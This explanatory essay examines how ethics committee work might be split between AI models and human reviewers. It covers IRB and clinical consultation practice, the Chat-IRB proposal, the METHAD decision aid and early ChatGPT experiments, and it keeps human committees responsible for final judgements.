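# Dividing ethics committee work between AI models and people

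## What ethics committees do and why models are being considered for the work

An ethics committee is a group of people who give opinions on moral questions in medicine or research. There are two main kinds. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews studies on people, and a study cannot begin without its approval. A clinical ethics committee advises hospital staff, patients and families on ethically difficult decisions about care, such as whether to continue life support for someone who will probably never wake. Its advice is usually not binding. Since 2023, researchers have been trying out language models on parts of both jobs. A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It uses that ability to answer written requests, so a committee could give it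 an application or a case summary and ask which ethical issues arise.

### How a study wins approval

The United States has about 2,300 review boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (GAO, 2023), a report by the congressional audit office. Most are in universities. Their members are typically clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders and lay people, and many boards have no research ethicist or moral philosopher, the bioethics researcher Joel Jiehao Seah says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025). *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes England's more centralised system. The Health Research Authority, a public body, oversees 67 committees, each with up to eighteen expert and lay members. Each committee meets once a month for about four hours and considers roughly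 six studies, spending about forty minutes on each. It can give a favourable or an unfavourable opinion, but most often it gives a provisional one, with a list of changes the researchers must make first.

One application shows the course of a review unusually well, because twelve UK committees received it without their members knowing that others had it too. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes the application, which was for a trial of about 4,500 premature babies who needed blood transfusions. Some neonatal units stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which practice better prevents a serious gut disease. The researchers submitted an application form, the study protocol, a two-page information sheet for parents, a CV, a sponsor's letter and an insurance certificate.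 The application was likely to cause trouble because babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out, and because the information sheet said that care outside the trial might carry more risk.

A committee with expertise in studies on children met a researcher in person. It had no objection to opt-out consent, but it asked for a change to the sentence about risk, which it thought "could be considered coercive". The committee accepted the researchers' new wording and gave the study a favourable opinion. Another committee also met a researcher in person and exchanged letters, but then refused approval. Its members thought parents must sign something, whether to opt in or out.

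Over the whole exercise, eleven of the twelve committees wanted changes to documents, and the researchers wrote a median of 941 words in reply to each committee. The median time from meeting to final decision was 14 working days. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered the opt-out process invalid.

### How a clinical case gets advice

Clinical ethics consultation developed in American hospitals in the 1970s, when organ transplants, intensive care and life support raised questions that doctors had not faced before. Since 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required each to have some mechanism for handling ethical questions, according to the overview *Clinical Ethics Consultation*. For *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018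 and got answers from 462. They estimate that 86% of US general hospitals have a consultation service.

The word "committee" is slightly misleading, because only 16% of active ethics services generally bring a case before the full committee; 65% send a small team and 19% a single consultant. Nearly half of the people who do the work are doctors or nurses, about 3% are philosophers, and 2% are ethicists. Only 8% of them have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

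Suppose a man lies unconscious in intensive care after a stroke. The hospital can find no relative or friend, and his doctors disagree about whether to keep him on a ventilator. *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports that critical care societies recommend that a multidisciplinary committee review decisions for patients with nobody to speak for them, so one of the doctors calls the ethics service. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* describes the ethics team at the University of California, Irvine, which includes several physicians and members from nursing, legal and risk management, and spiritual services, and which in most cases meets the treating team within 24 hours.

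The consultants read the man's chart, as 93% of services often or always do, and talk to the staff. They may also go to the bedside, though only 63% of services do that often or always. They want to know how likely he is to recover, and whether a neighbour or a family doctor remembers him saying anything about such treatment. Fox and colleagues found that, on average, services recommend a single best course in 46% of cases, set out a range of acceptable ones in 50%, and recommend nothing in the rest. The advice usually goes into the medical record, but the treating doctors make the decision, and some evidently ignore the advice. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) reports that one respondent to the same survey, asked what would help their ethics programme, wished that physicians would take the committee's recommendations seriously when these went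 against their own inclinations.

### Principles, criteria and three terms

Both kinds of committee draw on four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. These have become the most widely used framework in medical ethics. Respect for autonomy means letting people make their own decisions if they are able to. A competent adult, for example, can refuse a transfusion that would save her life. Beneficence is the duty to do good, as when a nurse presses for better pain relief for a patient who cannot ask for it. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm, as when a surgeon declines to perform an operation that is more likely to disable the patient than cure him. Justice concerns fair distribution, and a hospital violates it by giving the last intensive care bed to a donor's cousin instead of a sicker patient. The principles are not ranked. In the stroke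 case, beneficence may favour the ventilator and respect for autonomy may count against it, and the framework does not determine which should take priority.

Regulators have turned similar principles into conditions for approving research. Under the US Common Rule, a board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets every condition on a list. HHS's *45 CFR 46.111 Criteria for IRB approval of research* requires researchers to minimise risks, for example by using procedures that patients would undergo anyway. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Selection of participants must be fair, and researchers must seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative and adequately protect privacy. Vulnerable people need additional safeguards, and the US Social Security Administration's copy of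 the rule lists children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and those at an economic or educational disadvantage. Under the same text, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of the findings on public policy, so a reviewer who raised them would be making an ethical point outside the board's remit.

These criteria rely heavily on words like "reasonable" and "adequate", so a reviewer can notice that a criterion applies without knowing whether a study meets it. The dispute over models is about the gap between these two abilities, principle coverage and contextual judgement. Principle coverage is the share of the ethical principles, requirements and issues relevant to a case that a review identifies. If ten issues matter and the committee raises seven, its coverage is 70%, though somebody has to draw up the list of ten, and the figure ignores any irrelevant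 points the committee also raised. Contextual judgement is deciding what a principle requires in a particular case, given the people, their culture, the institution and facts that may not be in the file. In the trial of premature babies, a reviewer needs coverage to notice that opt-out enrolment raises a question about consent, and contextual judgement to decide whether parents whose baby went into intensive care yesterday have really agreed to anything by staying silent.

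The remaining term, complementarity, is a high standard because it requires people and a model together to do better than either does alone. If the committee finds seven of the ten issues and a model finds eight, together they must find at least nine. If they find only eight, the institution could have had the same coverage from the model alone.

### Delay, thin staffing and disagreement

Complaints about slow review are old and come from many countries. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* reports that when the organisers of a Canadian perinatal project applied to 16 research ethics boards, each board had its own form, and approval took a median of 42 days, with a range from 4 to 443. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports that in this more recent trial the decision took over 90 days at a quarter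 of the centres and close to a year in some countries. The paper leaves open whether the cause was overloaded committees, incomplete applications, bad procedure or honest deliberation about a difficult consent process.

Whether a model can help depends on what causes the delay. A pre-review, which checks for missing or unclear material before the committee considers an application, could plausibly shorten delays caused by incomplete paperwork. It would do much less about delays caused by sixteen boards reviewing one project separately. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports a survey of people with experience of such trials, in which only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members supported the current system of independent review at every site. Their complaint is about how review is organised, which governments can fix without AI.

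Both kinds of committee are thinly staffed. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American review boards are run by a one-person office. On the clinical side, Danis and colleagues found that 71% of hospitals paid nobody specifically for ethics work, after excluding implausible answers. Fox and colleagues estimated that between 2000 and 2018, the number of case consultations in US general hospitals rose from 35,000 to 68,000 a year, while the number of people performing them fell from 29,000 to 27,000.

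That growth happened almost entirely in large hospitals. In the year before the survey, the median ethics service handled 32 cases in hospitals with 500 beds or more, and one case in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. Half of all US general hospitals are that small, and only 55% of them handled any cases. Size alone does not explain the difference, since consultations per bed also rise steeply with hospital size. Half of the respondents from the small hospitals said their greatest challenge was that staff did not use the service. Funding was less of a concern, as 71% of them thought it was sufficient for consultation, compared with 32% in the largest hospitals. A model that saves consultants time is of little use where staff don't call them. A model that a night nurse could question directly might be more useful, but that is a rather different job from assisting a committee. Most hospitals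 would struggle to tell whether a model of either kind had improved their ethics advice, because only 19% have a formal process for evaluating the advice they give now.

Disagreement between committees is perhaps the most awkward of these problems because it affects the quality of decisions. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two exercises in which the Health Research Authority sent one study to many committees. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if at least half of the committees had raised it. They then divided each committee's number of top themes by its total number of themes, so a committee that made only widely shared points would score 1. Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They raised 130 themes, including eight top themes, and their average score was 0.23. Nine gave a provisional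 opinion and six an unfavourable one, and it was not clear from the minutes why the six had been harsher. Twenty committees reviewed a study of sleeping boxes for newborn babies who share a bed with a parent. Their average score was somewhat higher, at 0.35, and their opinions split fifteen to five.

These scores need careful reading because the committees could not question the researchers, as they normally would, and because most of the rarely raised themes in the herbal medicine exercise were administrative, such as a clarification to an information sheet. The score also rewards agreement whether or not the majority is right, so a committee that alone spotted a serious danger would score lower for raising it. Still, researchers have a fair grievance if one committee refuses a study that another would have passed, and participants may have one too if the laxer committee failed to protect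 them.

Trace and Kolstoe also went through the minutes on the premature babies. All twelve committees discussed opt-out consent but still split nine to three. A model that flagged the issue would have added nothing new, whereas in the herbal medicine exercise it might have drawn a committee's attention to points the committee had overlooked. Flagging such points can reduce the disagreement that comes from overlooking them, but it cannot settle a dispute over what valid consent is.

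In *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025) presented hypothetical studies to an early version of ChatGPT at Kyoto University. They were prompted by variation between committees and a suspicion that the quality of review was falling. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In November 2025, Seah said that review boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, though some were becoming more open to it.

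Some supporters of dividing the work, including Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) in *Chat-IRB?*, would have models check for omissions and leave the difficult judgements to committee members. Others would also let models make some of the judgements. Opponents would keep ethical review with people because they believe that weighing a case is a human responsibility that a committee should not hand over even in part. Some of this disagreement is about values, which experiments cannot settle, but much of it depends on whether models find issues that committees miss, whether people are better judges of culture and circumstance, and whether committees that consult a model reach better decisions than those that do not.

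## The case for dividing the work: models check for omissions, committees judge

The Chat-IRB paper by Porsdam Mann and colleagues is the main statement of this view, though it deals only with research committees. They propose that purpose-built models check applications before researchers submit them and carry out first reviews. Committee members would then have more time for complex, sensitive or high-risk studies, and would make every final decision. They attribute some of the delay and inconsistency in reviews to boards' lack of a searchable database of past decisions, without which a board may treat two similar studies differently and not realise it. The paper sets out a design, reports no results from a working system, and ends by calling for pilot studies.

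### Building a model for one committee

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) tested four off-the-shelf models and found that they could identify some ethical issues in research proposals, but with important omissions. Such models may also lack a particular hospital's policies or its committee's reasons for rejecting earlier studies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose supplying this knowledge through fine-tuning and retrieval.

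Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected text, which adjusts some of the numerical weights that determine its output. Developers would first train the model on regulations, guidance on trial design and the research ethics literature. They would then train it on the committee's own records: past applications and consent forms, the queries it sent to researchers, minutes and decision letters. Somebody has to collect these records and check them for bias and confidential details. An institution that wants to keep the records in-house could run a smaller, openly available model on its own servers.

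Retrieval gives the model relevant documents without changing its weights. Software converts each passage from policies, guidelines and past decisions into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds their text to the request sent to the model. If a hospital changes its rule on storing blood samples, staff can replace one document without retraining the model. Committee members can also see which documents an answer drew on.

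Committee staff, members and lawyers would test the model before it went into use, partly by comparing its output with earlier decisions on similar studies. Regular audits would then compare its recommendations with the committee's final decisions, and developers would use the differences to train it further.

This last part of the design is hard to reconcile with the aim of catching omissions, because a model that developers keep correcting towards a committee's decisions will learn to overlook what the committee overlooks. Agreement with past decisions also doesn't show that a model is right. The committees that reviewed the trial of premature babies were split, so a model could match some committee's decision whether it approved or refused the trial. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that records can have blind spots, for instance about groups that past research left out, and they propose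 audits and feedback from a wider range of people. Outside guidance is probably more useful than the committee's own archive for finding omissions. The archive is more useful for showing a committee that it is about to contradict its earlier decisions.

### The four uses

The premature-baby trial can illustrate what the authors have in mind, although no model had any part in its actual review.

In pre-review screening, the model would read the whole application package and list missing or contradictory information, possible breaches of law or policy, and any mention of vulnerable people. It would also suggest whether the study is exempt from review, eligible for a faster "expedited" review, or in need of review by the full board. In the premature-baby trial, it should at least flag that the participants are newborns and that the information sheet contains a doubtful sentence about risk. *Should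 RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?* (Seah, 2025), a conference talk on research ethics committees (RECs), shows a staff analyst currently doing this first check. Screening by a model would therefore mainly save staff time, and staff would still decide which flags matter and which route the study takes. The suggested route deserves the most suspicion, because if staff wrongly accept "exempt", the study may never reach the committee members who are meant to judge it.

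Researchers could run the same check on their own drafts. Grohmann (2025) proposes a narrower division, in which a tool called EthicAlly helps researchers in the social sciences and humanities before they submit, and people do the committee review. She argues that ethics rules designed for biomedicine often fit these fields poorly, and that researchers in parts of Europe and in poorer countries lack suitable training and committees with the right expertise.

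An application that passes screening would go on to preliminary review, where the model would use relevant guidelines and past decisions to produce a report summarising the study's aims, methods and ethical issues. The model would also tentatively assess the risks and benefits, and members would treat this assessment as a starting point before deciding for themselves whether the risks are reasonable. This is much more than checking for omissions. Suppose the model's report on the premature babies stated that the trial adds little risk because hospitals already use both ways of feeding. A member who read this before the protocol might never ask whether a distressed parent would see it the same way. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members will engage less deeply if they believe a model has already done the hard part.

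Consistency checking comes later, when the committee has a decision in mind. The model would compare the proposed decision, or the changes the committee wants, with the committee's past decisions, institutional policy and expert guidance. It could also flag differences between the protocol a funder approved and the one before the committee, or the description in the consent form. For example, a committee might be about to refuse the premature-baby trial because it considers opt-out consent invalid, when its records show that it accepted opt-out consent in another trial two years ago. The members would then have to explain the difference or think again. One explanation might be that parents in the earlier trial had weeks to consider.

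In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah said he preferred the term "decision summary" to "precedent", because a board should be free to depart from an earlier decision for good reasons and to disregard one that was a mistake. Checking new decisions against earlier ones might make a committee more consistent, but it would do less to reduce disagreement between committees, particularly about social research, where the risk may be damage to someone's reputation and reasonable boards estimate it differently.

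Decision support would happen during deliberation. A member might ask how parents in earlier neonatal trials had responded to opt-out consent, and the model would search the institution's files and the internet and return a report with references. The members would choose what to ask, check that the references support the claims, and make the decision. In Seah's later sketch of such a system, members could also consult it by voice in the meeting, and the minutes would record their exchanges with it.

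### Committees with few resources

Keymanthri Moodley of Stellenbosch University, the consultant Rohit Malpani and Andreas Reis, an ethics officer at the World Health Organization (WHO), raised objections on behalf of committees in low- and middle-income countries. According to the published reply, they were concerned about the resources such a system needs, how it would handle research in these countries, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All three worked on WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which includes a chapter on the risks and benefits of using AI for ethics review.

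In *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards, and challenges experienced by members* (Seralegne, Wangamati and colleagues, 2022), board members in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, described too few staff, no office for administrative work and no standardised system of review. A board in that position is unlikely to have a well-organised digital archive for training a model. Francis Kombe, who once waited nine months for ethics approval of his master's project and received a single comment, has since worked on a review tool for African researchers. *Rewriting the ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence* (Kombe, 2025) reports that one of the main difficulties was getting the past records needed to train it.

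The reply, *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), has Seah as its first author. It grants that committees in poorer countries would probably find it harder to develop a model suited to their circumstances, but it denies that the concerns are peculiar to them. It then makes a case for building the tools anyway:

- Developers would need research ethics scholarship centred on these countries, which could attract investment in open-access work that people could read and models could train on.
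- Existing WHO or UNESCO programmes could help to create a training resource and review tool that stays available if international funding for ethics education dries up.
- A model could provide a "minimal acceptable standard" of review where trained people are scarce, especially when a decision is urgent.
- A national system could be a first defence against exploitative research. It could help to stop "IRB shopping", in which researchers take a study from board to board until one approves it, and "ethics dumping", in which they move a study to a poorer country because a committee at home would not allow it.

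The argument about capacity has some force. Most of the Addis Ababa members had training in research ethics, but most considered it basic, and they reported limited expertise in clinical trials, genetics and traditional medicine. A reminder to check who may reuse a participant's genetic data could help such a board now. For traditional medicine, the board would probably have to wait for the local scholarship that the reply is meant to encourage.

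A national system could also show a board that another board has already refused the same study, which a single committee has no way of knowing. A shared register of refusals would do this without a language model. Ethics dumping is harder to detect, since the refusal may have happened abroad, or the researchers may never have asked at home. A model could flag that a control group would receive less than the usual treatment, but to judge whether that is exploitation, someone would have to know what the local clinic offers and whether the participants could ever afford the new drug.

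Automation bias remains the strongest of the three concerns. The boards that stand to gain most from a model's prompts are also the least able to recognise a bad one. Seah himself raised the problem of users who lack the expertise to evaluate a model's reasoning, in the interview about the paper by Porsdam Mann and colleagues. The "minimal acceptable standard" makes this worse because the model would be used in place of missing reviewers. A fallible check is more attractive if nobody competent will ever look at the study, but waiting may be wiser if a competent review is three weeks away.

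### The argument in premises

The case for dividing the work rests on something like the following premises:

1. A model can compare every application with a large body of principles, rules and earlier decisions, and it does not tire. (Empirical)
2. Committee members sometimes overlook principles and requirements that matter. (Empirical)
3. Members know, or can find out, things about local people and circumstances that are not in the file, and they use this knowledge better than a model would. (Empirical)
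4. Members can answer for a decision to the people it affects, and a model cannot. (Partly empirical, since it depends on whether anyone really holds members to account)
5. Checking for omissions and judging the case are separate enough for a model to do one and people the other, without making the people worse at their part. (Mostly empirical)
6. Each part of the work should go to whoever does it better, provided that those who make the decision are answerable for it. (A value judgement)

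If all six are true, models should check for omissions and committees should judge.

Models do not tire, but that alone does not make them reliable, because a model can make the same mistake in a hundred reviews. The importance of this advantage depends on how much people miss. Seah argued in his talk that tired or hurried reviewers recall facts badly, and that the clinicians who make up most of a typical committee fit reviews around patients and teaching. This is plausible, but only tests of coverage can show whether models find what such reviewers overlook.

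Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that training a model on local records "largely addresses" the worry that it would be insensitive to local context. If they are right, committee members' local knowledge is a weaker reason for leaving judgement to people, and the argument has to depend more on answerability. But they are probably too optimistic, because records leave out much of what members know. A model trained on the minutes of the herbal medicine exercise, for example, would learn that some committees were harsher than others but not why.

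An example in the WHO guidance gives some support to local judgement. New Zealand legalised assisted dying for people likely to die within six months, which led to interest in an algorithm to identify them. The algorithm appeared feasible and potentially accurate. A national group with Māori, consumer, legal, clinical and other perspectives then asked when and where the prediction would appear, who would see it, and how seeing it might affect those caring for the patient. None of these questions could be answered by measuring the algorithm's accuracy. But the group also works with a detailed checklist, so the example does not show that a model would have failed to raise them.

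Brian Earp, who co-wrote the Chat-IRB proposal, asked Kusterbeck who is ultimately responsible if a model misses something important. If people make the final decision, they are clearly responsible when they weigh a known issue badly. Responsibility is less clear when a consent form omits a serious risk, the model reports nothing missing, and a member approves the study without noticing the omission. Seah regards legal liability as unsettled. He also prefers to talk about relying on a model rather than trusting it, because trust is appropriate towards someone who can be held responsible.

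Opponents most directly attack the assumption that the two kinds of work can be separated, and even Seah has moved away from a neat boundary between them. He once told *Science* that Chat-IRB could help a board "handle your more mundane matters, so that you can focus on the substantial stuff". He now asks whether there might be good reasons for a model to do some of the substantial stuff too.

### A family asks doctors not to tell

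A clinical ethics committee could divide its work in a similar way. In an invented case, Mrs Haddad, 81, comes into hospital with jaundice and weight loss, and a biopsy shows pancreatic cancer. Her son asks for the results before anyone has spoken to her, and a doctor tells him. The next morning he and his sisters ask the team to keep the diagnosis from their mother. They say that in their family children carry bad news for their parents, and that she would stop eating if she heard the word "cancer". The oncologist wants to offer chemotherapy. The son, who has been interpreting for his mother, offers to tell her that it is a treatment for her liver. The oncologist calls the ethics service.

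A consultant gives the case notes to a model and asks what the team may have overlooked. A good checklist would include these questions:

- Has anyone assessed whether Mrs Haddad can make decisions about her care?
- Has anyone asked her how much she wants to know, and whom she wants to decide?
- Do the law and hospital policy allow doctors to withhold a diagnosis, and on what grounds?
- Could she validly consent to chemotherapy if she believed it was a treatment for her liver?
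- Apart from the family's word, is there any sign that the news would harm her, such as a history of depression?
- What harm could silence do, for example if she overheard the diagnosis or lost the chance to settle her affairs?
- Should a professional interpreter replace her son?
- Did the doctor have permission to give him the results?
- What should a nurse say if Mrs Haddad asks what is wrong with her?
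- How long can the decision wait?

Some of these are easy to miss. A team caught up in the argument with the family might overlook the interpreter, and it might prefer not to think about the breach of confidentiality that may have started the trouble. A checklist that covered all four principles would probably also include a point about justice, which has little bearing on this case.

The team cannot use the checklist to find out what Mrs Haddad wants. With her children out of the room, a nurse and a professional interpreter could ask her, without mentioning cancer, whether she likes to hear about her illness herself or would rather the doctors spoke to someone else. She might say, "Talk to my son, he deals with these things," and mean it. Respect for autonomy would then count in favour of the family's request, because she would have decided for herself what to hear. She might say the same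 words with a glance at the door, because she thinks she is not supposed to ask. Or she might ask whether this is what her sister died of. The nurse has to work out what she wants, and may need to come back the next day.

Mrs Haddad's answer will change the checklist. If she leaves everything to her son, the team needs to know whether that includes consent to chemotherapy, how she can change her mind, and who will ask her again in a month. A model could suggest these questions, but only if somebody tells it what happened at the bedside. If the nurse writes "patient defers to son" and leaves out the glance at the door, the model will have no basis for flagging the answer as doubtful.

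A search of past cases has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's records include another elderly patient with cancer whose children did not want her told, and the ethics service advised the doctors to agree. The two cases look alike in the records, but the earlier patient may have told a nurse that she did not want to know, and nobody wrote it down. If so, her case gives the team no reason to keep the diagnosis from Mrs Haddad.

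## The case for giving models a larger part

Some researchers would let a model advise on the decision itself, as well as look for omissions. For example, it might give doctors an opinion, which they could reject, on whether to go ahead with an operation. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) built an adviser of this kind, METHAD, at the Technical University of Munich and describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*.

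A model might also take part in a committee's deliberation, raising concerns and answering questions much as another member would. Mori and colleagues tried out ChatGPT with a similar role in mind. They argue that protecting participants requires a variety of opinions, and that institutions lack the resources to keep adding members.

Replacement would go further, because no committee would consider the case. It is hard to find anyone who openly defends this for research. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) says that some scholars have imagined systems that could partially replace review boards, and cites *IRB-draft-generator* (Godwin, Bryant and colleagues, 2024). But Godwin and colleagues built a tool to help researchers write applications, which a board still has to review. According to *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*,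 the researcher supplies a short description of the study, its hypothesis, its design and the criteria for who can take part, and the tool searches the medical literature and drafts a protocol.

In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) propose that boards use models to help screen proposals, which is also less than the title suggests. Universities have been similarly cautious. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* describes software that gives researchers feedback on draft applications, over 80% of which need edits. The software also suggests whether a study might be exempt from review, but the university warns researchers that it does not replace the official process.

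On the clinical side, Meier and colleagues expect that machines may one day replace human ethical decisions in certain settings, such as an emergency that requires more moral decisions than people can make in time. For the foreseeable future, they want METHAD only to support human judgement and plan no unsupervised use, but they would let it give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that nobody would bring to a committee.

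### How METHAD reaches a recommendation

METHAD is not a language model and cannot read case notes, so somebody first has to turn the case into as many as twenty values. Suppose a woman refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. The user enters her present health and what will probably happen to her without the transfusion. The user then enters how much the transfusion would add to her life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely it is to do so. A slider records whether she cares more about living longer or living better. The user also estimates the possible harms in the same way and enters how much risk the patient is willing to take.

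The remaining inputs are about her right to decide. The user records whether she is an adult and rates her capacity to make the decision as full, moderate, marginal or absent. If her capacity is impaired, the user also tells METHAD how closely any advance directive fits the present situation and how well a surrogate knows her wishes. If nobody knows what she would want, the recommendation is supposed to depend on benefits and harms alone.

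These values go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts, or nodes, joined by weighted connections. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, some represent ethical principles, and one holds the recommendation. A higher value in one node raises the value of the next if the connection's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Capacity, for example, has a positive connection to autonomy.

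To update a node, METHAD multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1:

new value = S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

Here the *a*s are the values of the nodes that feed in and the *w*s are the weights. With invented weights, suppose capacity feeds into autonomy with a weight of 0.8 and adulthood with a weight of 0.4, and S is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For a fully capable adult the total is 1.2, so autonomy has a value of 0.77. For an adult with no capacity the total is 0.4, so its value is 0.60. The autonomy node then passes its value on to other nodes, such as one for following the patient's preference. METHAD repeats the updates until the values settle.

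METHAD's final recommendation is a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). In a case like the transfusion, the number first rises sharply because the medical benefit is very large and the risk is small. It then falls as the patient's competent refusal takes effect, so METHAD recommends against intervening.

The map includes only three of the four principles. Meier and colleagues left out justice because theories of fair distribution conflict and health systems follow different ones. METHAD might therefore recommend intensive care for two patients when only one bed is free, and it would have no way to choose between them.

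The team used a genetic algorithm to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They took 69 cases from published collections and converted each into inputs and a label stating whether to go ahead with the intervention. The source often suggested a solution. Where it did not, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The algorithm started with random sets of weights, kept those whose recommendations came closest to the labels, combined them into new sets, and made occasional random changes, repeating this over many generations. The team also added copies of cases with a single input changed, to help the algorithm learn which facts made a difference.

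METHAD therefore learned to imitate committees, or at least committees as the casebooks described them and the team understood them. Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions are not morally objective, but they needed a source of definite answers.

### What the tests found

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and training ten versions on each. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to go ahead. METHAD's recommendations matched the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Its scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 in the training cases and 0.23 in the test cases.

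| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Requests for, or provision of, futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

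Most of these groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and the three mental health cases are too few to support any. The overall 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a crude rule such as "always treat" would have done on the same cases.

METHAD did best on refusals, even though refusals by competent patients had caused the most trouble during development. At first its scores for treating such patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels. Most of the training cases paired a large benefit and little risk with treatment, and too few involved patients who refused such a treatment. Ethicists recognised the mistake because they largely agree about competent refusal, so the team could correct it by adding more variations in which autonomy decided the matter. A similar bias might go unnoticed in more contested or unusual kinds of cases.

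METHAD can also assess only whether to start or continue a treatment. It could not have advised Mrs Haddad's doctors on whether to keep her diagnosis from her. It could have assessed her chemotherapy, but only after someone had done the difficult part of finding out what she wanted.

Even the more medical inputs call for judgement. Meier and colleagues note that people who have not lived with a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have. If a doctor makes this mistake when filling in the form, it will affect METHAD's recommendation. An algorithm that weighed the principles perfectly would still depend on the contextual judgement of whoever entered the numbers.

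### METHAD compared with ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out eight months after METHAD. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares the two but does not score them against each other, because their inputs and outputs differ too much. Its main example of ChatGPT's work is a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave it in 2023, in which a woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean section even though a complication could endanger her and the baby.

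ChatGPT accepted a description of the case in ordinary words and replied with a paragraph on each of the four principles. This is far more convenient than filling in twenty values, and it restores the principle of justice. Meier thinks ChatGPT dealt well with beneficence and justice, but it repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically indicated. Its answer also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake would be ethically equivalent to overriding it for the baby's. In Meier's view, only the danger to the baby could justify operating against her will. People who think a competent woman may always refuse surgery would reject even that justification, but they would still want a committee to notice that the two reasons differ.

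Both systems mishandled a competent patient's refusal. Meier's team could trace METHAD's error to its training cases, whereas nobody can inspect a large language model's weights in the same way. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer. METHAD gives no argument, but an ethicist can look up how heavily it weighs capacity and can object if the weight seems wrong.

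Language models and METHAD are also prone to different mistakes. A language model may invent a fact and present it convincingly. METHAD cannot do that, but it ignores any fact that its form has no space for. In an example from Meier and colleagues, the form has no space for harm to quality of life, so METHAD would recommend excruciating treatment to gain an extra year of life.

Meier puts most weight on METHAD always recommending a course of action, whereas companies often restrict chatbots to listing considerations. A single recommendation helps when doctors have to act, but it is a poor fit for the many consultations that end with a range of acceptable options. A METHAD score of 0.55 might mean that either course is acceptable, or that strong reasons on both sides nearly cancel out, and a family would need to know which.

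Meier would like a tool that combines a definite numerical judgement with a justification in words. Such a tool could use a language model to fill in METHAD's form from the case notes and then explain the result. People could still inspect the weights, but the language model could misread the notes, and a fluent explanation might make the misreading harder to spot. Somebody would have to check the twenty values against the patient.

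The comparison is better evidence about the two formats than about accuracy, because it uses one case and a 2023 chatbot. Meier says later models may not have the same faults. He still concludes that people should make the real decisions for now and that both kinds of system are better suited to teaching moral reasoning.

### ChatGPT as a discussion partner

The Kyoto experiment used an even earlier model, the January 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. It could not process a document as long as a real research plan, so Mori and colleagues described each hypothetical study in no more than 100 words. They asked eleven questions. Some tested whether ChatGPT knew the main ethical guidelines, and others asked what researchers should consider in four studies:

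- blood tests and memory tests for people with dementia
- a long questionnaire and brain scans for people with depression
- lumbar punctures for people with dementia
- a skin cancer drug for people with pancreatic cancer

Two research ethics experts then discussed the answers, drawing on published papers. They did not score the answers, and no committee reviewed the same studies, so the experiment cannot show whether ChatGPT would have added anything to a committee's discussion.

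ChatGPT's answers included some sensible points, such as the risk of headaches and infection after lumbar puncture, and the need to support depressed participants during and after the study. But much of the text was the same from one study to the next. The answer on blood tests even included advice about placebos, although nobody in that study received any treatment. The answer on the cancer drug included advice on caution and monitoring, but left out whether patients would have to give up an established treatment to take part, which a committee member with some knowledge of cancer trials would probably have asked first.

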